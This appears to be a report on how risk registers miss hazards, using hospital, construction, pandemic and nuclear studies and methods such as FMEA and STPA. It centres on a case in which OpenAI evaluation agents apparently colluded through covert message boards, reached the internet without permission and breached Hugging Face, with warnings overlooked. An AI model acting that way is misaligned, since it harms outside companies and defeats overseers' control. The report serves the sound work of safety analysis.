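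Cybersecurity was one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, and ExploitGym was one of the tests for it, so the incident arose from the company's effort to measure a hazard on its list. But the hazard that emerged was agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative, during a test, in cooperation with other agents they should have had no connection to. Two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, come close to covering this, so a strict reviewer could call the hazard underrated rather than unlisted. "Unlisted" fits better because these categories do not decide releases and OpenAI had no test for this combination.

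This kind of failure was already known. OpenAI points out that reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in an unintended way, has been familiar for a decade. Its example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) proposed ways to test whether agents can communicate covertly, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) named collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of agents can go wrong. Neither paper predicted 700 agents attacking a company over a scoring rule, but a reader could have used either to design a test in which agents that should be isolated have a chance to communicate.

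OpenAI could also have monitored these evaluations with software it was already running on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. The software reads models' written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. The company later found that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

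Staff had several chances to notice earlier:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file. It was the first entry on what became the earliest message board.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.
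- On 4 July, agents overloaded a shared internal server and it went down. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the board, and the cyber evaluations resumed.
- On 16 July, after the attack, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day staff connected the activity to Hugging Face.

These events were different kinds of warning. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, so the team's observation in late May seems never to have reached them. The alert of 27 June is a clearer example of a warning that was not acted on. People who could have stopped the evaluation knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved, but they let it continue, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

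Axios does not report how many other alerts the staff on call were handling or what they thought the agents would do next, so it is hard to judge how bad the June alert looked at the time. Even so, a rule about who must stop a run, and when, would probably have made more difference here than a better list.

Accounts differ slightly on what ended the attack. OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. METR found that the activity also dropped on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Both may be true. Hugging Face would have had a harder time stopping the attack if the runs had continued.

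Evaluators now test for this hazard. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated cyber evaluations to test whether the model would attack targets outside its task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result reflects what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see. Still, describing and measuring the hazard had not made the next model less prone to it.

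### Hacking skill, a listed hazard

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since the first version of its framework in December 2023 and noticed the danger growing in time to act. It measured the risk partly through capture-the-flag exercises, which are similar to ExploitGym. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might reach High, the second-highest level in its framework.

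The highest level is Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown weaknesses and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. On 6 August 2026, staff concluded that they could not rule this out for Astra. OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), delayed the release. In September it released GPT-6 Astra with stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies and monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI had therefore caught the hazard through its process before the model reached the public.

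Outside confirmation came on 1 December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In AISI's view, the results support the Critical rating.

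The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An earlier test by the security company Irregular had more moderate results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible, since the targets were different and Irregular did not test the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It is still debatable how well protected a system has to be to count towards the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not have to settle this before delaying the release, because it acted when it could no longer rule the threshold out.

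Specialists underestimated the pace of AI progress even on a listed hazard, cyber capability. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over one year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies task length by about 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said after the Zero Energy result that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

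The success was also narrower than it looks. The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than four weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI was carefully tracking how well its models could hack, but missed that some of them had already started hacking unasked.

### How much five cases can show

These five cases are enough to refute the claims that a list will cover every hazard that matters and that lists are useless. We cannot estimate from them what share of missed hazards had been described before the event. Three of the four here had been, but even if the four were a random sample of all missed hazards, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

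These failures are included because they were surprising and became public, so they are not a random sample. Hazards that developers notice and fix before release usually go unreported, so a collection of famous failures will make any process look worse than it is. The sample is also biased in the other direction because it cannot include hazards that nobody has noticed yet, so unknown hazards are probably more common than one in four.

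All five cases involve OpenAI's models, partly because of OpenAI itself and partly because of how much it has published. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. Few of those incidents have a public timeline as detailed as the one for Hugging Face. Without that detail, a reviewer cannot tell whether a hazard was missing from the list or was listed and ignored.

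The cases also overlap, so they amount to perhaps three independent pieces of evidence. Flattery and emotional dependence went through the same release process in the same month, and the break-in and the Critical rating both concern hacking. Classifying the cases took judgement too, most of all for the break-in.

The cases are more useful for suggesting where to look. Only emergent misalignment required a new discovery. For flattery, dependence and the break-in, people inside the company already had the knowledge, and a risk manager could usefully ask why it did not reach those running the tests or making the decision.

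| Case | List in force | Described before? | Did a test cover it? | Who noticed first | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Preparedness Framework version 2, plus OpenAI's usual pre-release checks | Yes, in the Model Spec and staff discussions | No | Expert testers, vaguely; then staff and users after release | Unlisted, with a weak warning unheeded |
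| Emotional dependence on chatbots, as of April 2025 | The same | Yes, in OpenAI's own system card and research | No | OpenAI, during early testing of GPT-4o | Unlisted |
| Emergent misalignment, February 2025 | Preparedness Framework, first version | Apparently not; surveyed experts did not expect it | No | Outside researchers | Unknown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework version 2 | Yes, in research on reward hacking and collusion | No; monitors existed but did not run on these evaluations | An internal OpenAI team, in late May | Unlisted, then unheeded |
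| Hacking skill of Astra models, 2026 | Preparedness Framework version 2 | Yes, tracked since 2023 | Yes | OpenAI, in its own tests | Caught, though specialists underrated the pace |

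## Drawing up the list: what registers leave out and why

Someone had already described three of the four missed AI hazards, but they were not on the list used to decide releases. Hospitals, building sites and governments also leave known hazards off their lists, and researchers in those fields have measured how much is left out.

### How staff fill a register

Teams mostly rely on four methods to draw up the list. In brainstorming, people who know the work suggest what could go wrong, often with a facilitator who takes them through it step by step. With a checklist, they compare the work against hazards already written down. A taxonomy gives them categories to think about. On a building site, these might be the kinds of energy that can injure someone, such as gravity, motion, electricity and pressure. Finally, teams review past incidents, their own and other people's.

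Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a more formal procedure that hospitals adopted from industry. A team maps a process, names the ways each step could fail (the failure modes), scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe how an English cancer centre did this for lung radiotherapy. One physicist drafted 34 failure modes from old risk assessments and personal knowledge of the process. Colleagues scored them separately, then met for two hours and removed two and added four, which left 36. The list took about 30 hours of staff time.

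Other teams produce much longer lists. Gilmore and Rowbottom found published analyses of radiosurgery, a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, that listed from 86 to 409 failure modes. Part of the difference is how finely teams divide their entries, so a longer list isn't necessarily more complete. The lung team, for example, entered "planner produces undeliverable plan" once, though several different mistakes can lead to it.

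All four methods draw on what people remember or have written down, so they ought at least to be good at collecting known hazards.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a chart that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the test's instructions and detailed figures.

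College students saw a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full chart had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. The full chart was shown to 93 students, while 29 saw one without the starting system, ignition and mischief (such as vandalism), and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine. The researchers later gave the full chart and the first shortened one to car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

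| Share of starting failures (%) | Students, full chart | Students, short chart 1 | Students, short chart 2 | Mechanics, full chart | Mechanics, short chart 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
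| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |

Students with the full chart of reasons a car might fail gave 39% of failures to the three branches that the first short chart omitted, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students with the short chart should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and spread most of the rest over the battery, fuel system and engine. The 47% is based on other students' guesses, not on how often cars fail for each reason. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on the chart they are given, whether or not they know much about cars.

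A second study got the same result and also found that people who saw a short chart judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. If the same holds for a risk register, leaving out a hazard both hides it and makes the whole system look safer.

Mechanics put 21.5% under "all other problems" when the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and his co-authors called them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same chart. The groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the gap may be partly due to chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. Managers are also prone to the bias, which Dubé-Rioux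 and Russo found among hospitality professionals in 1988.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the effect arose mainly because causes missing from the chart did not come easily to mind. Confusion about which branch a cause belonged to made the effect worse in some cases. They also tested whether people trusted the chart to include the main causes by varying how believable its cover story was, and found that credibility explained none of the effect.

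Dubé-Rioux and Russo reduced the bias by having people think of more causes themselves. This takes little effort, but it can backfire. In Ofir's experiments, people asked for more reasons gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. People with more knowledge relied on the causes they recalled, not on how hard recalling them felt. So the remedy probably works best with people who know the system, and a team that runs out of ideas after twenty minutes should not conclude that it has found everything.

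Managers usually circulate a draft register and ask, "Is anything missing?", which puts reviewers in the position of the students with the short chart. Colleagues at the cancer centre began with one physicist's 34 entries and added only four. Nobody knows how many they would have listed if they had started from a blank page, but it would be safer to have each reviewer write a list before seeing the draft.

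The layout of the list matters too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when a chart showed it as two branches instead of one. Similarly, a company may give a risk more attention just because it takes up three rows of the list instead of one.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, Emmons and colleagues (2018) developed a checklist to counter these biases in aerospace. They validated it by surveying experts, which is weaker evidence than comparing how many hazards teams find with and without it.

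### Counting what lists miss

Field studies can check a list against hazards that other people identified or against accidents that happened. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) took the first approach with three British construction projects. It examined method statements, the documents in which a contractor sets out how a job will proceed and what could go wrong. The highest share of relevant hazards identified was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7% of the method statements identified every hazard they should have. Carter and Smith judged the statements against current knowledge, so every missing hazard was already known.

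In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) showed 287 American workers photographs of real sites in which 17 safety professionals had already identified the hazards. The workers recognised over 60% of gravity hazards, such as falls, but about 15% of pressure hazards, 8% of chemical hazards and 5% of radiation hazards. Photographs give no smell or sound and no time to look around, so the overall rates are probably lower than they would be on site. These limits less easily explain the gap between categories, because the same workers looked at the same photographs.

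Hospitals can check their lists against incident reports. The FMEA at the English cancer centre had not predicted 13 of the 38 incidents reported in lung radiotherapy over two years. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a similar study in which the FMEA missed 13 of 33. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber checked hospital teams' lists for two antibiotics against 22 reported incidents and found that the teams had missed nine. The miss rates in the three studies range from 34% to 41%. The true rate could be higher or lower, since reporting is voluntary and staff cannot report errors that nobody notices.

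The hospital teams missed similar things. Seven of the nine problems missed in Shebl and colleagues' study were doses that nobody gave. The cancer centre's team missed thirteen problems. Nine were delays or problems with appointment times, two were images that staff should have taken but did not, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had mostly discussed what people might do wrong, not what they might fail to do. They also suspect that the scoring system directed attention to physical harm that is easy to measure. These twelve were everyday problems that any clinic knows about, so they were unlisted rather than unknown. The thirteenth, a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable, is the only likely unknown.

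The misses at the cancer centre were also minor, and none of the 38 incidents harmed a patient. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) found more serious gaps at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. On the same day, two groups of five staff with matched backgrounds analysed the service. One used a hospital version of FMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique, in which a facilitator asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?", and listed 61. Only 17 of those 61 fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, and 11 partly matched one. None of the FMEA group's 12 top-rated risks had a full match on the other list.

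Earlier investigations had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one health service to another. Both groups largely missed these risks because they worked from a diagram showing only the steps the clinic controlled. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood. Someone in the FMEA group raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, but the group "parked" it because it did not fit the format, and it never reached the final list. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

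The groups differed in time, method and people, so the study cannot show which of these caused the mismatch. The problem with the diagram is clearer, and construction has a similar one. Uddin and colleagues report that crews who analyse their own jobs cannot capture hazards that other crews create nearby.

Experts also tend to miss certain kinds of hazards, as Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980. They are slow to detect harm that builds up gradually. People had long known that coal power led to mining accidents, for example, but were slow to discover the effects of acid rain. Experts also overlook single events that can disable several safeguards at once, such as the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

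A listed hazard can also be overlooked because it ranks too low. At the cancer centre, calling the wrong patient in for treatment scored 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection. These multiply to a priority number of 40, which put it 31st out of 36. Coaching patients' breathing when they did not need it ranked first, with 400. The scores were also unreliable, since for half of the original 34 entries, colleagues' scores differed by more than five points out of ten on at least one of the three scales. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend ranking by severity first, which moves the wrong patient into the top ten.

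### Pandemics on the register

The UK government's public National Risk Register of 2017 described an influenza pandemic that could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. In a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, which would include a new coronavirus, the government estimated up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had long studied influenza, and the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, could not easily be adapted to another disease. The strategy focused mostly on coping with the consequences of a pandemic and too little on stopping the spread. The Inquiry also criticised planning around a single worst-case scenario.

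Under the four-way classification, a large coronavirus outbreak was mainly an underrated hazard. It was not unknown, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks. It was also partly unheeded. In 2016 health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice and identified problems with quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did too little about them.

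It was sensible to plan for influenza, which had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but planners were wrong to let past pandemics set the limits of the plan. Slovic and colleagues describe a much older example from the geographer Robert Kates, who reported in 1962 that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they should worry about.

US-listed companies must describe their main risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. Loughran and McDonald, in *Management Disclosure of Risk Factors and COVID-19* (2020), searched the filings from 2018 and found that fewer than 21% contained any pandemic-related term. The other companies had not listed the hazard publicly, though some may have had it on an internal register.

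The figure can also overstate preparedness, because a filing that lists "war, earthquakes and pandemics" in one sentence counts as a mention, though the company may have had no plan. Regulators discourage generic risk factors, so companies had some reason to leave out a hazard that would hit all of them. But if each company leaves out the hazards it shares with the others, investors won't see those hazards even if they read every filing.

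### Taxonomies of AI risk

A developer can now start from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that researchers have collected from published frameworks and papers. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) introduced the database with 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into seven domains and 23 subdomains. By the end of 2025 it had more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

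The database is most useful for showing how incomplete the individual lists are. On average, the original 43 documents covered 34% of the subdomains, and the most comprehensive covered 70%. A developer that started from any one of them would have had large gaps, much as the students did with the short chart.

Readers may mistake the database's 1,700 entries for a complete list. Some entries repeat the same risk in different words, and the database can include only published risks. Its categories have also had gaps. The researchers added a subdomain for risks from multiple AI agents in 2025, the year before OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. The balance of entries may also mislead, because it reflects what people write about rather than how often each kind of failure occurs. In the first version, about 65% of the risks arose after deployment and about 10% before it,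 yet the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing.

Broad categories also create false confidence. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals" loosely covers emergent misalignment, but nobody reading that phrase would have thought of the experiment that revealed it, so a team that ticks the category has not found the hazard. Uddin and colleagues cite similar warnings that construction workers using safety checklists may look only for the hazards on the form and feel safe once they have dealt with them.

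A team therefore does better to write its own list before consulting a taxonomy. The taxonomy can then reveal whole categories the team forgot, and the team can record why it rejected the ones that do not apply. Starting with the taxonomy saves time, but it may limit the discussion before anyone has thought about the particular model.

### What a register does well

Registers are still useful and worth the time they take. With about 30 hours of work, the cancer centre predicted 25 of the 38 incidents, and 18 of those 25 came from just five failure modes. The check that should have caught the error failed in only two of the 38 incidents, and imaging at the first treatment caught both errors.

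A register also preserves knowledge of hazards on large projects, which outlast many of the people who work on them. A hazard that an engineer discovers during design may matter to a maintenance crew years later. Crossrail's *Project Wide Hazard Record Process* (2023) describes the record kept by the company that built London's newest cross-city railway. The record covered safety hazards identified at any stage of the project, across the design and construction contracts for the central section and the contracts for the trains and depot. For each hazard, it had to include the origin, the safety measures and the organisation responsible for managing it.

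Naming who is responsible may be the most valuable part of such a rule. Somebody would have had to take charge of patients moving between the London clinic and other health services, or write down that nobody had. OpenAI would have had to do the same for emotional reliance. The company would not have learned anything new from a register entry, but the entry could have made someone responsible for getting a release test built.

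Registers can also improve with use. The English cancer centre added four failure modes after comparing its list with its incident reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes software that links staff's incident reports directly to the list, which led analysts to add 16 failure modes in a little over 15 months. Potts and colleagues argue that discussing risks may improve safety as much as the list does, because it makes a team more alert to them. They did not measure this effect, though staff who took part found the workshops useful.

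## Improving the list: control analysis, independent teams and estimates of what is missing

Teams can improve a list by asking different questions about the system. A second team working separately also helps, because comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed.

### Failing parts and unsafe commands

FMEA, the method that the English cancer centre used, goes through a system one part or step at a time. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that a team considering each part separately will not easily discover how the parts affect one another. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, notes that FMEA offers no guidance on identifying failures, so the result depends heavily on what the analysts already know.

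The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in the early 2000s. A team using STPA starts with the losses it wants to prevent. It then looks at the commands that people and machines give (control actions) and works out when each would be unsafe and why a person or machine might still give it.

Control analysis can uncover accidents in which no part fails. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe a controller that shuts a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit. The controller works as designed, but it shuts the reactor down during every start-up, when operators expect the pressure to pass that limit and consider it acceptable.

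### STPA in four steps

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent write and install changes to the software that runs its website. An engineer must approve each change.

The team begins by naming losses and hazards. The shop does not want its customers to lose money or private data, or to lose control of its own software. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The hazards here include the website running a harmful change and the agent making changes faster than staff can reverse them. The team turns each hazard into a design rule, such as "staff must be able to reverse any change before it does serious harm".

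In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information they get back. The engineer can approve a change or stop the agent, and the agent can install approved changes. The engineer receives the code, the test results and the agent's explanation of what it did. Monitoring software also checks the agent's work, but only after each session ends. The diagram already shows a weakness, because most of what the engineer knows about a change comes from the agent that wrote it.

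In the third step, the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Two of the engineer's commands give eight cases:

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change | An urgent security fix waits while attackers exploit the flaw | The change deletes customer records | The engineer approves before the tests finish, or the agent edits the code after approval | A standing approval stays in force after the shop switches to a more capable model |
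| Stop the agent | The agent goes on making harmful changes | The agent stops halfway through moving a database, and the website fails | The harmful change has already reached customers | The agent restarts before anyone has found the cause |

Finally, the team asks why each case might happen. The engineer might stop the agent too late because the monitoring alert arrived after the session ended, or because company rules require a manager's approval first. The team also asks how a correct command could fail to work. For example, the engineer might stop the agent promptly, but a scheduled job the agent created might keep running on another server.

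The answers become requirements. For example, an approval should apply only to the exact version of the code that the engineer saw, and stopping the agent should also cancel its jobs and withdraw its passwords.

An FMEA of the same shop would list a crashed test server, a lost network connection and an engineer who approves a bad change by mistake. It would be less likely to include the late alert, because the monitor, agent and engineer all work as intended in that case.

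STPA can also miss things, partly because the diagram usually shows the system as its designers imagine it. A team using STPA on OpenAI's cyber evaluations would have had to ask who could stop a run and on what information, which was the weak point when staff received the alert in June 2026. But the diagram would probably have shown the agents as isolated from one another, because OpenAI meant them to be. Rebstock cautions that nobody can guarantee that such an analysis produces a complete set of questions.

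### What the nuclear studies found

Three nuclear industry studies are often relevant to arguments for STPA, and two of them involved John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, published a comparison of six methods in 2013. Its team explained the work at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). One test case was a real event in which the steam turbine driving a pump shut down after the plant had called for the pump. A switch on a valve had sent the signal that activates the turbine's speed controller too late. According to Thomas, in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, no component had failed. He carried out the STPA without knowing about the event, and his list of possible causes included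 the late switch signal.

This result is good but narrow. The team worked through only one of the system's commands, since covering every method and example in full would have taken 500 or 600 pages. Thomas's slides list more than a dozen possible causes for that one unsafe command, including failed sensors and corrupted signals. Someone reading the list before the event would not have known which cause mattered. Teikari reports that no other method in the comparison found the scenario, though he takes this from an introductory text on STPA. EPRI's own team doubted that any single method could be both complete enough and affordable, and recommended combining them.

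Thomas later ran a larger exercise for the NRC, described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). Fifty-nine NRC staff took part in some or all of 11 sessions. In the workshops, randomly assigned groups of two to eight people received descriptions of two real nuclear systems. Both systems contained flaws that professional teams using traditional methods had overlooked and that had led to real events, but the groups were not told this. All the groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

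The exercise shows that newcomers can learn STPA and use it to find important flaws. But no similar groups spent the same time on the same systems using FMEA, so the exercise does not establish that STPA was the reason they succeeded. Fresh reviewers might have noticed some of the flaws with any method. The exercise also favoured STPA because it used systems on which traditional methods had already failed, and the groups could ask an expert about the method.

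In their own account for the report, NRC staff were most concerned about a company that relies on similar equipment throughout a safety system and argues that this is acceptable because STPA has found all the significant hazards. The quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the people who did it, and the NRC had no criteria for judging that competence and no guidance for reviewing the results. A regulator who received an STPA from an AI developer would face the same difficulty, probably with fewer experienced reviewers.

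The least favourable study is Koivisto (2025), *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which analysed a backup cooling system for the spent fuel pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant already had a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the chance of an accident by listing the sequences of events that lead to it and adding up their probabilities. STPA found all 40 component failures and all four operator errors in that assessment. It described the operator errors in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that the benefits for the PRA did not justify the extra time.

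Koivisto, who works for the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, did the research for a master's thesis funded by the energy company Fortum. He carried out both the analysis and the comparison, which may have made a match more likely. The system was also easy for older methods to analyze, because it is fairly simple and has no automatic control. Koivisto expects STPA to be more useful as nuclear plants come to rely more on software. He found that experts valued the control diagram most, because it put information from many documents on one page.

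He also points out that STPA has no built-in way to rank what it finds, which matters because the lists get long. When Williams and Clark combined STPA with fault trees for an imaginary reactor's water supply, they got 256 combinations of events that would cut off the supply, compared with 36 from fault trees alone. Adding possible events to a fault tree multiplies the combinations, so the increase does not mean the plant has 220 more problems worth fixing. One clearly practical result was that eight of the 18 digital components played no part in this loss, so security staff could concentrate on the other ten. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, according to Teikari, an STPA found more hazards than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additional ones was particularly significant.

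The evidence supports using STPA where people and software make decisions that affect one another. There is much weaker evidence that STPA beats other careful methods for the same effort. None of these studies gave matched teams the same system and hours but different methods, although such a trial would cost little compared with a reactor or a frontier model.

### Control analysis at AI companies

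AI agents that work alongside staff fit that description well. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques that leading AI companies could borrow from other industries. It gives STPA its lowest positive rating, "encouraged", below "recommended" and "strongly recommended".

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, makes a stronger case for STPA. He found that the developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. When he applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside a company, he found causes of failure in the organisation as well as in the technology. For example, security staff lacked the authority to insist on a shutdown. He concedes that other systematic methods might have found the same things, and he compares STPA with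 unstructured discussion, which is a weaker baseline than FMEA. On the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The most detailed application of STPA is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a typical frontier developer whose own engineers use an AI coding agent. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. From this hazard, they used STPA to identify a case where the order to shut down the agent comes only after the agent has done harm, because either the warning was delayed or the company's decision procedure was slow. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading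 to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly identifies commands with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

Carlucci and colleagues also checked whether the published frameworks assign each responsibility to someone. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Someone inside a company may well have that authority without the public knowing. Still, an auditor can ask who has it, a question that would not come up in a test of the model.

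STPA is less suited to safeguards that weaken gradually, so the researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to study how ordinary variations in people's work combine. They describe a company in which exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code each month. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the same pressure to work faster causes them all, so several safeguards weaken together.

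The researchers had no operational data to show whether any of these candidate hazards occurs in practice, and they did not rank them. They say that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly produce a different list.

Some developers may want AI to do the analysis, and Mylius thinks STPA's small, well-defined steps would make this easier. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that AI analysis tools have hazards of their own. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, or a tool could send out a report that still contains errors. The researchers applied STPA to the analysis tool itself and derived 29 principles for governing it.

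### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem takes much less time than STPA. The leader describes the plan, tells the team to imagine that it has failed spectacularly, and asks everyone to write down the reasons. Team members then take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007.

Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 experiment, reporting that people who imagined an event had already happened were 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that these people gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good. This difference matters for a risk register because a team can easily list more hazards without finding any important ones.

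In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for handling an epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or its cons alone. A premortem could therefore help an overconfident team, but the experiment does not show that the students' confidence became more accurate.

The most relevant evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the serious problems that people on the real project had missed. The experiment used a single scenario,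 and brainstorming is again a fairly weak comparison.

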